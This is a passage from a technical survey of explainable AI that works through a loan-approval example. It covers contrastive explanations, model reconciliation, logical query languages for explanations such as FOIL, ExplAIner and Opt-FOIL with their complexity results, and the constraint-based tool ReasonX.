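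The revised definition also assumes that the user draws every inference she can, another problem that McAreavey and Liu credit to Borner. Suppose the officer knows that her office records a guarantor only when there is also collateral. Under the revised definition, "a guarantor" is then a complete explanation, because she can deduce the collateral. Borner's definition leaves a fact out only if she is already certain of it, so the explanation would include both the guarantor and the collateral.

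Even that rule assumes that the officer has worked out what follows from the facts she knows, and a real officer may not have. If she knows the lending rule, B's income and collateral, and the rejection, then B's file is the only context left in *K*. She is therefore certain of everything in it, so she has no informative explanation under either Halpern and Pearl's definition or Borner's.

### Asking why one outcome occurred rather than another

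A user's question can show what they don't know. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that people usually ask "Why P rather than Q?" and rarely just "Why P?" Here P is the *fact*, and Q, the *foil*, is often what they had expected. Miller cites studies of context-aware applications and a virtual aviation pilot in which users particularly wanted answers to such contrastive questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, however, reports the view that people also ask plain "why" questions, out of curiosity, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them.

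The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good answer cites a difference, namely a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events leading up to not-Q. Miller turns this into conditions on a pair of settings for the same variables, one actual and one hypothetical. The actual setting must be part of a cause of the fact, and the foil must not have occurred. The hypothetical setting must be part of a cause of the foil under some change to the model. The two settings must differ on every variable, and no larger pair may meet these conditions.

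Miller's example is a program that classifies an image as a bee. All the features it uses, including the six legs, are causes of the output. But a fly also has six legs, so the only answers to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" are the stinger and the four wings instead of two.

Dennis Temple argued that contrastive questions are not a new kind of question, because "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that only the second question requires a full account of both P and not-Q. Someone who has counted only the wings can say why the image shows a bee rather than a fly, but can't list everything that made it a bee. But Lipton's reply depends on there being more than two outcomes. The lender only approves or rejects, so "rejected rather than approved" adds nothing to "rejected". For B, Miller's conditions pick out employment and the guarantor, as the earlier definition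 of a contrastive explanation already did.

Miller adapts EX1–EX4 to take the user into account. The user must be certain that the fact occurred and the foil didn't, and the pair must be a contrastive cause in every context in *K* where its actual half holds. The pair must also be minimal, and the user must have been unsure of both halves. McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's version has the same faults as the original conditions, and they build two variants, one based on Halpern's revision and one on Borner's. All three versions fit one scheme, which works with any of the underlying definitions of explanation.

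### Comparing two applicants

The contrast is more informative when it concerns someone else. B is likely to ask, "Why did you approve A and not me?" *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) formalises such questions in *description logics*, which are languages for stating rules about classes and facts about individuals. Large medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT use them.

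In an example from Mahmood and colleagues, a company hires Alice and not Bob. It hires qualified people who are experts in AI, and anyone who publishes in an AI field is an expert. Both candidates are qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in mathematics. The fact that Alice is hired is explained by a *justification*, a minimal set of statements from which "Alice is hired" follows. For the foil, "Bob is hired", they look for a minimal set of missing facts that would make it follow too.

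Simply listing the justification next to the missing facts can confuse the reader. Bob would qualify if mathematics counted as an AI field, but "mathematics is an AI field" explains nothing to someone who doesn't know that Bob publishes in mathematics. Mahmood and colleagues therefore require an explanation to separate what is already true of the foil from what is missing. They also drop facts that are true of both Alice and Bob, such as being qualified, which leaves the fact that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob doesn't.

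The same method gives B two answers: A has long employment and B doesn't, or A has a guarantor and B doesn't. It omits income and collateral because both applicants have them. A worse answer would pair long employment, as the reason for A's approval, with advice that B find a guarantor. B would then have to compare two different routes to a loan. Mahmood and colleagues measure this mismatch by counting the statements on either side that have no counterpart on the other. The mixed answer scores 5, and each of the matched answers scores 0.

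In a simple description logic without negation, a computer can find a matched answer in polynomial time. It takes any justification for the fact, replaces one person's name with the other's, and checks which of the resulting statements are missing. Comparing two classes for one person, as in "Why is Bob a theorist rather than an AI expert?", is harder. Deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is NP-complete in the simple logic. In a richer logic with negation, it is complete for ExpTime, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

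If the knowledge base includes negation or other incompatibilities, the missing facts may also contradict what is known about the foil, and the explanation then lists the conflict. When Mahmood and colleagues ran their program on 41 public knowledge bases, such conflicts occurred in 4 per cent of cases. The answers were short, with an average of 1.35 facts about the first individual and one missing fact about the second, and took an average of 0.39 seconds. However, a script chose the questions, so the test doesn't show whether the answers address what people find puzzling.

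A foil shows what the user expected but not why she expected it. An officer who asks why the lender rejected B might believe that the file lists a guarantor or that collateral alone is enough. She needs a different answer in each case.

### Repairing the user's beliefs

*Model reconciliation* describes those beliefs explicitly. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A user who doesn't know that an action has a precondition may see a shorter plan than the program's and wonder why the program didn't choose it. The explanation is a shortest list of changes to her model of the task that makes the program's plan optimal in her model too.

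*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) restates this in logic. The agent has a set of statements from which a conclusion follows, and the user has another set from which it doesn't. The task is to find a smallest set of the agent's statements that makes the conclusion follow when added to the user's. For example, let the agent hold {*a*, *a* → *b*} and the user {¬*a*, *a* → *b*}, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The conclusion *b* doesn't follow from the user's statements. Adding *a* to them would produce a contradiction, from which anything follows, including ¬*b*. So she has to drop ¬*a* before adding *a*, and then *b* follows.

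Rules and facts are both just statements here, so an explanation can supply either. That covers the user who knows the whole file and not the rule. The table shows the smallest additions for several users, none of whom believes anything false:

| What the user already accepts | Addition that explains A's approval | Addition that explains B's rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The lending rule | Verified income and long employment | No long employment and no guarantor |
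| The rule and the applicant's income | Long employment | No long employment and no guarantor |
| The rule, income and collateral | Long employment, or a guarantor | No long employment and no guarantor |
| The whole file, but no part of the rule | "Income with long employment leads to approval", or the same for income with collateral and a guarantor | "Approval requires long employment or a guarantor" |

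The additions in the first row are the minimum abductive explanations. An abductive explanation therefore suits a user who understands the model completely but knows nothing about the applicant.

To find a smallest addition, Vasileiou and colleagues use the relation between minimal conflicts and minimal corrections that also links abductive and contrastive explanations. Take an officer who knows the rule, B's income and B's collateral, has no view on B's employment, and wrongly believes that B has a guarantor. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

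1. It deletes her belief in the guarantor, which contradicts the lender's file.
2. It checks whether the rejection now follows from her remaining beliefs. It doesn't, because B might have long employment or a guarantor.
3. It finds a minimal set of the lender's statements whose removal would leave approval possible, say {"no long employment"}. Any successful explanation must include something from this set.
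4. It picks a smallest set of statements that hits every set found so far, here "no long employment" alone, and checks again. The rejection still doesn't follow, since B might have a guarantor.
5. It finds another such set, {"no guarantor"}. The smallest set that hits both contains both statements, and the rejection now follows.

Each candidate is as small as the sets found so far allow, so the first one that works has minimum size. These sets are B's contrastive explanations. If the officer had already known about B's employment, the algorithm would have found only {"no guarantor"}.

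Vasileiou and colleagues note that deciding whether there is an explanation of at most a given size is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In practice, the difficulty depends on how much the user's model differs from the correct one. They took twelve standard planning problems and made user models by deleting parts of the correct model. When they deleted several preconditions and effects from every action, the search method of Chakraborti and colleagues did not finish any problem within 25 minutes, while the new algorithm solved all twelve, the slowest in 136.5 seconds. The older method was sometimes faster when the models were more similar. On one block-stacking problem, it took 9.5 seconds and the new algorithm took 125.

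A minimum explanation can still be too long to read. Vasileiou and colleagues deleted or altered up to 80 per cent of the clauses in logic problems from solver competitions, and one of the resulting explanations had 708 clauses. Further information can also overturn a short explanation. In planning, a user who learns of one more action might again think a shorter plan is possible, until she also learns what that action requires. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also defined a longer kind of explanation, the shortest one that no further correction from the agent's model can overturn.

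Reconciliation can also explain why there is no plan. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies it to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists for such a system, so a planner's failure to find one doesn't prove that there is none. Sarwar's explanations use sets of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped.

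### When the user model or the lender is wrong

All of this takes the user model as given. In the planning experiments, Vasileiou and colleagues knew what the simulated users believed because they had made the deletions themselves. A lender has to guess what an officer believes. If it wrongly assumes that she knows about B's employment, it will mention only the missing guarantor, and the rejection still won't follow from what she believes.

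One remedy is to keep several candidate user models and choose an explanation that works for all of them. Suppose the lender is sure that the officer knows the rule, B's income and B's collateral, and thinks it 80 per cent likely that she also knows about B's employment. Mentioning only the guarantor succeeds with probability 0.8. Mentioning both the guarantor and B's employment always succeeds, but usually tells her something she already knew. The set *K* represents what the officer is unsure of, so it can't represent the lender's uncertainty about what she knows. Asking her would settle the matter but add a question to the exchange.

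If the lender can't list the candidates, it could show explanations to many officers, ask whether the decision now makes sense to them, and train a program to predict their answers. This gives up the logical guarantee, because an explanation would count as good if similar officers had accepted it, whether or not the conclusion followed from their beliefs.

The assumption that the agent is right is harder to repair. For their planning tests, Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's model is correct and complete and that only the user's can contain errors. They consider this reasonable because an agent can only explain from its own view of the problem. But suppose B has a guarantor and the office lost the form. The officer's belief is then true and the file is wrong. The algorithm deletes her belief, adds "no guarantor", and reports success because the rejection now follows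 from what she believes.

The definition minimises what the user has to add but doesn't count what she has to delete. Vasileiou and colleagues contrast this with theories of belief revision, which require a person to keep as many of her old beliefs as possible. The deletion step also removes enough of her beliefs to make the rest consistent with everything the agent holds, even where the disagreement has nothing to do with the decision she asked about.

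Requiring the explanation to be true, as Halpern and Pearl suggest, would rule out "no guarantor" in principle, but it wouldn't help the lender, whose only evidence about the guarantor is the file. The officer may have better evidence, such as a copy of the form, but in model reconciliation she has no way to present it. She would need an exchange in which either side can turn out to be wrong.

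## Logical query languages that state what an explanation must contain

Researchers usually write a separate algorithm for each notion of explanation. A loan officer who wants something slightly different, such as the shortest explanation of A's approval that avoids employment if possible, needs someone to write another. Database users instead write a query that describes the data they want, and a general program works out how to find it. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposes the same approach for explanations. In its language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), the model takes the place of the database, and an *explanation query* is a formula that lists the conditions an explanation must meet.

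### Building a query in FOIL

Variables in FOIL stand for partial instances. Formulas combine two basic relations using "and", "or", "not", ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"):

- Pos(*e*) holds if *e* has no open features and the model's output for it is 1.
- *e* ⊆ *z* holds if *z* has all the values that *e* has, and perhaps more. Logicians call this relation subsumption.

The lender's four features give 3⁴ = 81 partial instances. Pos holds for five of them, the approved applicants, and ⊆ holds for 625 of the 6,561 ordered pairs. Formulas do not refer to the model's internal workings, so the same query applies to a decision tree and to a neural network.

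Users have to build everything else from these two relations, starting with the property of having no open features:

Full(*e*) := ∀*z* (*e* ⊆ *z* → *z* ⊆ *e*)

This is true of applicant A, since no other partial instance contains all of A's values. It is false of (1,1,⊥,⊥), because (1,1,1,⊥) has the same values and one more. With Full, one can require the lender to approve every completion:

AllPos(*e*) := ∀*z* ((*e* ⊆ *z* ∧ Full(*z*)) → Pos(*z*))

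AllPos holds for (1,1,⊥,⊥) but not for (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), where applicant B is a counterexample. AllNeg is the corresponding formula for rejection, and it holds for (0,⊥,⊥,⊥). The formula for a weak abductive explanation *e* of an applicant *a* follows directly:

wAXp(*a*, *e*) := Full(*a*) ∧ *e* ⊆ *a* ∧ (Pos(*a*) → AllPos(*e*)) ∧ (¬Pos(*a*) → AllNeg(*e*))

Let *a* be applicant A and *e* be (1,1,⊥,⊥). A's file is complete and contains both values in *e*. Since the lender approves A, the third condition requires it to approve every completion of *e*, which it does. The last condition concerns only rejected applicants. Five partial instances meet all the conditions for A, including A's whole file. To keep only the minimal ones, let *z* ⊂ *e* mean that *z* has some of the values of *e* but not all, and add a condition:

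AXp(*a*, *e*) := wAXp(*a*, *e*) ∧ ∀*z* (*z* ⊂ *e* → ¬wAXp(*a*, *z*))

This excludes (1,1,1,⊥), because (1,1,⊥,⊥) is already enough. It leaves (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,⊥,1,1), which are A's two abductive explanations.

FOIL has no names for individual features, so a user who wants to ask about guarantors must pass in a partial instance that marks the guarantor feature. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, a bank asks whether its model would ever accept a married applicant without children. The bank uses the formula ∃*z* (Pos(*z*) ∧ *u* ⊆ *z*) and sets *u* to the partial instance with just those two values. By changing *u*, it can use the same formula for every question of the form "Would the model ever accept someone like this?"

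A query can also express the loan officer's demand that a guarantor should make no difference. Arenas and colleagues call a decision biased if some instance that differs only in protected features gets the opposite output. If the guarantor is the protected feature, B's rejection is biased by this definition. With ∃ in front, the formula tests whether the model makes any biased decision. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that this definition covers only one of many forms of unfairness.

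### Which queries are easy to evaluate

A program can't evaluate a formula by trying every partial instance, so it has to use the structure of the model. For decision trees, this always works in polynomial time if the formula contains only "there is" or only "for every". The bank's question about married applicants and the formula for Full are both of this kind, though no formula using only "there is" can express Full. AllPos, as written above, mixes "there is" and "for every", because it has one "for every" inside the condition of another.

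Arenas and colleagues therefore tried building Full, AllPos and AllNeg into the language. Formulas that otherwise use only "for every" can then express abductive explanations. The queries in this larger fragment are all tractable for a class of models exactly when two particular queries are. One takes three partial instances and tests whether the first can be filled in further so that it forces approval but stays compatible with each of the others. The other does the same for rejection. Both are tractable for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, but NP-hard for decision trees. Other queries in the fragment can still be tractable on trees. By this measure, perceptrons are easier to query than decision trees, which people usually regard as the standard example of an interpretable model.

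An applicant is *stable* if changing any single feature would leave the decision the same. One query tests whether a partial instance has a completion that is both approved and stable. Under the lending rule the answer is always no, because any approved applicant would lose the loan without verified income. For decision trees in general, the problem is NP-hard.

Another way to make evaluation easy is to restrict the model and allow every query. An *ordered binary decision diagram* is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and it tests features in the same order along every path. If every path also tests every feature, and no feature labels more than a fixed number of nodes, then any fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time to evaluate. The lending rule needs at most three nodes per feature. After the first two tests, for example, the lender has approved the applicant, has rejected the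 applicant, or still needs to see collateral and a guarantor. The restriction excludes many models because they have no diagram this narrow.

### Why FOIL cannot define a minimum explanation

Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* that no FOIL formula defines minimum abductive explanations, even if the models are all decision trees. FOIL can check whether one explanation contains another, but A's two explanations overlap and neither contains the other, so choosing the shorter one requires counting.

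The proof supposes that such a formula exists, with quantifiers nested at most *k* deep, and constructs two models on which the formula has the same truth value. Each model has a left and a right block of features and approves an applicant who has every feature in at least one block. In the first model both blocks have *N* features, while in the second the right block has *N* + 1. An applicant with all the features has two abductive explanations, the left block and the right block, but the right block is a minimum explanation only in the first model. Both models can be written as decision trees with roughly *N*² nodes. Each tree tests the left block and, at the first missing feature, moves on to the right block.

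Logicians compare two such models with an *Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game*. In each of *k* rounds, a player called Spoiler picks a partial instance from either model, and Duplicator answers with one from the other model. Duplicator wins if the picks in one model have the same ⊆ relations and outputs as their counterparts in the other. The applicant and the right-block explanation count as picks made before the game starts. If Duplicator can always win, no formula with *k* levels of quantifiers is true of one model and false of the other.

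Duplicator's strategy is to copy Spoiler's choices exactly on the left block. On the right block, she matches how many features are 0, how many are 1 and how many are open. She matches small numbers exactly, but large numbers only need to stay large. A pick splits a group of features into at most three parts, so at least one part of a group of 3ʲ⁺¹ features still has 3ʲ or more. If *N* is at least 3ᵏ, Spoiler therefore runs out of rounds before the extra feature shows. The supposed formula must give both models the same answer, although the correct answers differ. (In their later version of the proof, Arenas and colleagues set *N* to 2ᵏ, although the lemma they use requires 3ᵏ. The argument is otherwise unaffected.)

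If a lender's model has exactly four features, a FOIL formula can still pick out the shortest explanations, because "exactly one value", "exactly two values" and so on are all expressible. But that formula gets longer with every added feature, so it isn't one fixed query for all models. FOIL can also express minimum explanations where minimal and minimum coincide, as they do for the smallest set of features whose values determine every applicant's decision.

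### Why some FOIL queries are too hard

FOIL formulas can also be hard to evaluate. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, there is a fixed FOIL formula whose evaluation is hard for that level, even over decision trees.

These formulas alternate between "there is" and "for every". One might ask of the lending rule, "Is there a value for income such that, for every value of employment, there are values for collateral and the guarantor that lead to approval?" There is, because verified income with both collateral and a guarantor leads to approval whatever the employment. In FOIL, a user marks each group of features with a parameter, so the same formula works for any number of features. Adding groups adds alternations, which takes the problem to higher levels. Decision trees help only slightly, by letting a program check a final "for every" quickly from the leaves.

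Each FOIL formula can be evaluated within some fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, but no level covers all formulas. FOIL therefore does not meet the goal of evaluating every formula with a polynomial number of SAT-solver calls, unless the higher levels of the hierarchy equal lower ones, which most researchers doubt.

So FOIL needed both an addition and a restriction. The addition is a relation that compares how many features are defined, where *e* ≼ *z* means that *e* has at most as many defined features as *z*, and *e* ≺ *z* means that it has fewer. For example, (1,1,⊥,⊥) ≺ (1,⊥,1,1).

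The 2023 language, DT-FOIL, assumes that the models are decision trees and restricts quantifiers to the nodes of a tree instead of letting them range over all partial instances. Each node corresponds to a partial instance given by the answers on the path to it. The tree for the lending rule has nine nodes, and its approving leaves are (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,0,1,1). In DT-FOIL, AllPos(*e*) means that every leaf compatible with *e* is approving, which is quick to check.

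Any fixed DT-FOIL query can be evaluated in polynomial time. Checking that an explanation is minimum is coNP-complete on decision trees, so DT-FOIL can't define minimum explanations unless P = NP. Arenas and colleagues therefore extended DT-FOIL with quantifiers over all partial instances, provided that "there is" and "for every" don't alternate. The extended version can define minimum explanations, but only for trees.

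### ExplAIner

In 2026, Arenas and colleagues removed this dependence on trees. Their language ExplAIner takes AllPos and AllNeg as basic relations, alongside ⊆ and ≼. It needs both ⊆ and ≼ because neither can be defined from the other. If ⊆ could define ≼, FOIL could define minimum explanations, which it can't. Conversely, ≼ can't define ⊆. Swapping (0,0,0,⊥) with (⊥,0,0,0) keeps all sizes the same and so leaves ≼ unchanged, but it changes ⊆, because only (⊥,0,0,0) contains the values of (⊥,⊥,0,0).

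ExplAIner builds formulas in three layers:

- The *atomic layer* contains all first-order formulas that use only ⊆ and ≼, so they involve no model. Full belongs here.
- The *quantified layer* combines atomic formulas with AllPos and AllNeg, and may put "there is" in front. It allows "for every" only over partial instances with a single defined feature. It does not allow "not" in front of a quantified formula.
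- The *top layer* combines formulas from the quantified layer with "and", "or" and "not".

Atomic formulas can be evaluated in polynomial time, even though their quantifiers can range over all 3ⁿ partial instances, because their truth depends only on counts of features. For example, two features have the value 1 in both A and the explanation (1,1,⊥,⊥), and the other two have the value 1 in A and are open in the explanation. These counts determine every atomic statement about the pair, no matter which features they are. For *k* partial instances there are 3ᵏ possible patterns to count, and the formula fixes *k*. Arenas and colleagues translate the formula into a statement about these counts in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. They then use a classical result to remove the quantifiers, which leaves a fixed list of comparisons.

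Evaluating a formula in the quantified layer is in NP whenever AllPos and AllNeg are tractable. A proof of "yes" consists of partial instances that satisfy the formula's existential quantifiers. The restricted "for every" adds little work because it ranges only over partial instances with exactly one specified value. There are 2*n* of these for *n* features, or eight for the lender.

In the top layer, "not there is" does the work of "for every", and the query for a minimum abductive explanation becomes:

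mAXp(*a*, *e*) := wAXp(*a*, *e*) ∧ ¬∃*z* (*z* ≺ *e* ∧ wAXp(*a*, *z*))

This formula is essentially the one for a minimal explanation with ≺ in place of ⊂. For A, (1,⊥,1,1) does not satisfy it, because (1,1,⊥,⊥) has fewer values and also forces approval.

The syntax forbids alternation between unrestricted quantifiers, so some queries need a less obvious formula. A feature is relevant if there is an abductive explanation that contains it, but the definition of "abductive" already includes a "for every". The ExplAIner formula avoids the alternation by checking for a weak abductive explanation that stops being one when the feature is removed. For A's collateral, (1,⊥,1,1) is such an explanation, because removing collateral leaves (1,⊥,⊥,1), which doesn't force approval. This works in general because the weak explanation contains an abductive explanation, which must include the feature. Otherwise,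 the values left after removing the feature would still force the prediction.

### The Boolean hierarchy and d-DNNF circuits

The *Boolean hierarchy* contains the problems solvable by combining the answers to a fixed number of NP questions with "and", "or" and "not". NP is its lowest level. The next level contains problems where the answer is "yes" if the answer to one NP question is "yes" and the answer to another is "no". The query "Is *e* a minimum abductive explanation, and is collateral relevant?" has this form and needs two calls to a SAT solver, however large the model is.

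Arenas and colleagues prove that if AllPos and AllNeg are tractable on a class of models, then evaluating any fixed ExplAIner query on that class is in the Boolean hierarchy. They also show that the bound can't be much lower, because for each level of the hierarchy, some ExplAIner query is hard for that level over decision trees.

The condition covers more than decision trees. A *d-DNNF circuit* (deterministic decomposable negation normal form) consists of "and" and "or" gates, with "not" applied only to single features. It must meet two further conditions:

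- *Decomposable*: the inputs to an "and" gate have no features in common.
- *Deterministic*: no instance makes two inputs to an "or" gate true at once.

The original formula, *x*₁ ∧ (*x*₂ ∨ (*x*₃ ∧ *x*₄)), isn't deterministic because applicant A makes both sides of the "or" true. Rewriting it as *x*₁ ∧ (*x*₂ ∨ (¬*x*₂ ∧ *x*₃ ∧ *x*₄)) makes it deterministic without changing any decision.

These conditions make it easy to compute the share of completions that the lender approves. Shares multiply at "and" gates, because the inputs involve different features, and add at "or" gates, because the inputs never overlap. For (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), the "or" gate gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is then multiplied by 1 for the verified income. AllPos holds if the share is 1 and AllNeg if it is 0, so one pass through the circuit is enough to check both.

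For other models, only one of the checks is easy. For a formula that joins "or" clauses with "and", AllPos is tractable but AllNeg is coNP-complete. The bound still applies to queries that don't use AllNeg, such as the query for the nearest instance with a different decision.

### Computing an explanation with Opt-FOIL

So far, the user has supplied a candidate explanation and asked whether it meets the conditions, but usually she wants the program to find one. For some ExplAIner queries, finding an explanation is harder than checking one, because the search adds a "there is" to the front of the formula. If the formula already starts with "not there is", this creates the alternation of quantifiers that the syntax was meant to prevent.

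The usual target for such searches is FPᴺᴾ, the class of problems whose answers a computer can find in polynomial time with an *NP oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. In practice, a SAT solver serves as the oracle. Arenas and colleagues show that for at least one ExplAIner query, finding an answer is not in FPᴺᴾ even over decision trees, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

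They therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL. A query has the form min[*φ*, *ρ*], where *φ* is a formula from the quantified layer and *ρ* is an order from the atomic layer. The answer is a partial instance that satisfies *φ*, provided that no partial instance ranked better by *ρ* also satisfies it. This generalises preferred explanations. The table shows some queries for applicant A.

| Request | Query | Answer |
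|---|---|---|
| An abductive explanation | min[wAXp(A, *e*), ⊂] | (1,1,⊥,⊥) or (1,⊥,1,1) |
| A minimum one | min[wAXp(A, *e*), ≺] | (1,1,⊥,⊥) |
| A different one from (1,1,⊥,⊥) | min[wAXp(A, *e*) ∧ ¬((1,1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ *e*), ⊂] | (1,⊥,1,1) |
| One that also explains the approval of (1,1,0,0) | min[wAXp(A, *e*) ∧ wAXp((1,1,0,0), *e*), ⊂] | (1,1,⊥,⊥) |
| The nearest rejected applicant | min[Full(*e*) ∧ AllNeg(*e*), nearer to A] | (0,1,1,1) |

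The relations ⊆ and ≼ can even express "nearer to A". One applicant is nearer than another if the values it shares with A form a larger partial instance.

Opt-FOIL finds an answer by repeated improvement. For an abductive explanation of A's approval, it could proceed as follows:

1. It asks the oracle whether any weak abductive explanation exists. One does, so it constructs one feature by feature, asking each time whether the value can be 0, then whether it can be 1, and otherwise leaving the feature open. This gives A's whole file, (1,1,1,1).
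2. It asks whether a strictly smaller weak explanation exists and constructs one in the same way, which gives (1,1,1,⊥).
3. It repeats the step and gets (1,1,⊥,⊥).
4. It asks again, and the answer is no. So (1,1,⊥,⊥) is an abductive explanation.

Constructing each candidate takes at most 2*n* questions, and the number of improvements is also polynomial for any permitted order. Suppose that two candidates in the sequence were of the same kind, meaning that rearranging the features turns one into the other without affecting the order's parameters. An atomic formula can distinguish features only through its parameters, so repeating the rearrangement would produce a chain of improvements that eventually returns to its starting point. The starting candidate would then be better than itself, which no valid order allows. Each candidate must therefore be of a different kind, and only polynomially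 many kinds exist because an atomic formula depends only on counts. Arenas and colleagues conclude that every Opt-FOIL query is in FPᴺᴾ when AllPos and AllNeg are tractable.

A program must also check that *ρ* is an order. This is decidable, but the only known bound is triple-exponential space in the length of the formula. Arenas and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice, since the formulas for useful orders are short. The check is also done only once per query, not for each applicant.

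### Adding a user's preference

Suppose the loan officer wants to avoid employment, the slowest feature to confirm. Let Omits(*e*) := ¬(*v*₀ ⊆ *e*) ∧ ¬(*v*₁ ⊆ *e*), where she sets *v*₀ to (⊥,0,⊥,⊥) and *v*₁ to (⊥,1,⊥,⊥). Omits then holds if employment is open in *e*. One option is to make this a requirement:

min[wAXp(*a*, *e*) ∧ Omits(*e*), ≺]

For A, the query returns (1,⊥,1,1). But it has no answer for an applicant with only verified income and long employment, because every explanation of that approval includes employment.

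She could instead put the preference into the order. Let *y* be better than *z* if *y* omits employment and *z* doesn't, or if they are alike in this respect and *y* has fewer values:

(Omits(*y*) ∧ ¬Omits(*z*)) ∨ ((Omits(*y*) ↔ Omits(*z*)) ∧ *y* ≺ *z*)

Here ↔ means "exactly when". Minimising wAXp under this order still gives (1,⊥,1,1) for A, but for the other applicant it now gives (1,1,⊥,⊥) instead of no answer.

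Arenas and colleagues give the example of an order that disregards one feature when comparing explanations, and suggest gender as a feature that users may not want to compare. Under such an order, including the feature does not count against an explanation. If the officer's order disregarded employment, the only answer for A would be (1,1,⊥,⊥), the explanation she wanted to avoid. Keeping gender out of an explanation requires a condition like Omits.

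### Running times

The 2021 prototype evaluates FOIL queries that use only one kind of quantifier. Arenas and colleagues ran 60 random queries on 24 decision trees trained on random data, with 10 to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves. On a personal computer with 2 GB of memory, queries took 0.213 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds. The number of features affected the time most. They also wrote 20 queries by hand for trees of up to 400 leaves trained on school students' records, and natural queries took less than a second. All these queries come from the easy part of FOIL, so the tests didn't measure how long it takes to find a minimum explanation.

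The 2023 implementation does cover minimum explanations. It turns each query into a SAT problem whose variables specify whether each feature of a partial instance is 0, 1 or open. To encode AllPos, it marks the tree nodes that some completion can reach and requires that none of them is a rejecting leaf. For (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), the marked nodes include the root, both outcomes of the employment test and a rejecting leaf further down, so AllPos fails.

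Arenas and colleagues report times on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. They also used trees with 500 leaves that recognise handwritten digits from 784 black-or-white pixels. Adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed a tree's decision, while on an image of an 8 they could flip every pixel without changing it. A user would learn very different things about a model's reliability from these two queries, which is a practical reason for a language to offer both.

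The implementation handles all the queries in the 2023 paper but not the whole language. The general method for atomic formulas takes polynomial time, but its constant factor is too large for practical use, and nobody had found an efficient SAT encoding that works for all atomic formulas. The main evidence for ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL is complexity theorems rather than running times.

### What the languages leave out

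None of these languages has an operator for counting completions. ≼ counts the features in a partial instance, while AllPos and AllNeg hold only when all completions have the same output. Explanations that hold with probability at least δ depend on cases where the outputs differ, such as (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), where five of the eight completions are approved.

Shapley scores need even more. Arenas and colleagues point out that a language would have to count the positive completions of a partial instance and add up the results over every subset of the features. In 2021 they suggested borrowing both abilities from existing logics with counting and recursion, but the languages of 2023 and 2026 add neither.

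The theory also covers only yes-or-no features and outputs. The 2021 prototype handles numbers by dividing them into intervals. If a tree tests whether age is at most 16 and whether it is at most 24, and a query mentions 18, only four age ranges matter: up to 16, 17 to 18, 19 to 24, and above 24. The prototype represents these with four binary features. A careless conversion can make the tree exponentially larger, so the prototype produces a decision diagram with merging branches instead. This works for the queries the prototype supports, but an abductive explanation would also require excluding completions that put the same person in two age ranges, because such completions could make the explanation longer than necessary. Arenas and colleagues list multi-class outputs, non-Boolean features and structured feature values as open problems.

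They also leave open how to list and rank several explanations. Opt-FOIL can find an explanation different from one the user already has, but each further explanation requires a longer formula, and the complexity bounds don't cover formulas that keep growing.

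## From a user's own question and constraints to a formal request

Opt-FOIL can express the loan officer's wish for an explanation that avoids employment, but she would have to write the formula herself. She would find it easier to declare that employment cannot change, or to ask what would get B approved. Several programs build the formal request from input like this.

One of them, ReasonX, explains decision trees using constraints. In *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), the user names one or more instances, gives the decision each should receive, and adds linear equations or inequalities about their features. For example, if *F* is the actual applicant and *C* is a hypothetical one who gets the opposite decision, the user can write *C*.age ≥ *F*.age, because an applicant cannot become younger. ReasonX works with the numbers directly, whereas FOIL and its successors would first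 need age converted into yes-or-no features.

### How ReasonX builds and answers a query

Each path from the root of a tree to an end point is a list of conditions that must all hold, and ReasonX stores the tree as a set of such lists. To find what would change a rejection, it does the following:

1. It pairs every path to rejection, for *F*, with every path to approval, for *C*. The lending tree has three of one and two of the other, which makes six pairs.
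2. It adds the user's constraints to each pair and discards the pairs whose conditions can't all hold. Once *F* has B's values, two pairs remain.
3. If the user has chosen a distance to minimise, it finds the *C* closest to *F* within each remaining pair. The distance can be the sum of the changes to all features or just the largest change.
4. It projects the answer onto the features that the user wants to see, keeping whatever the other features imply about them.

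State and colleagues define these steps as operators of an algebra. Every operator returns a set of linear constraints, so a user can feed the answer to one query into the next. The operators run in constraint logic programming, an extension of the logic language Prolog that passes equations and inequalities to a solver. The program's rules closely follow the operators' definitions, which makes it easier to verify that the program implements them correctly. Users write their constraints in Python and never see the Prolog code.

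On the lending tree, a session about B's rejection would go as follows. The distance is the number of features that change.

| What the user does | What ReasonX returns |
|---|---|
| Sets *F* to B's values | B's path: *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 1, *x*₄ = 0 |
| Adds an approved applicant *C* | *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1; or *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 1 and *x*₄ = 1 |
| Requests the *C* nearest to *F* | (1,1,1,0) and (1,0,1,1) |
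| Asserts *C*.*x*₂ = *F*.*x*₂ (employment cannot change) | (1,0,1,1) |
| Asserts *C*.*x*₄ = *F*.*x*₄ (the guarantor cannot change either) | No answer |
| Retracts the last constraint | (1,0,1,1) |

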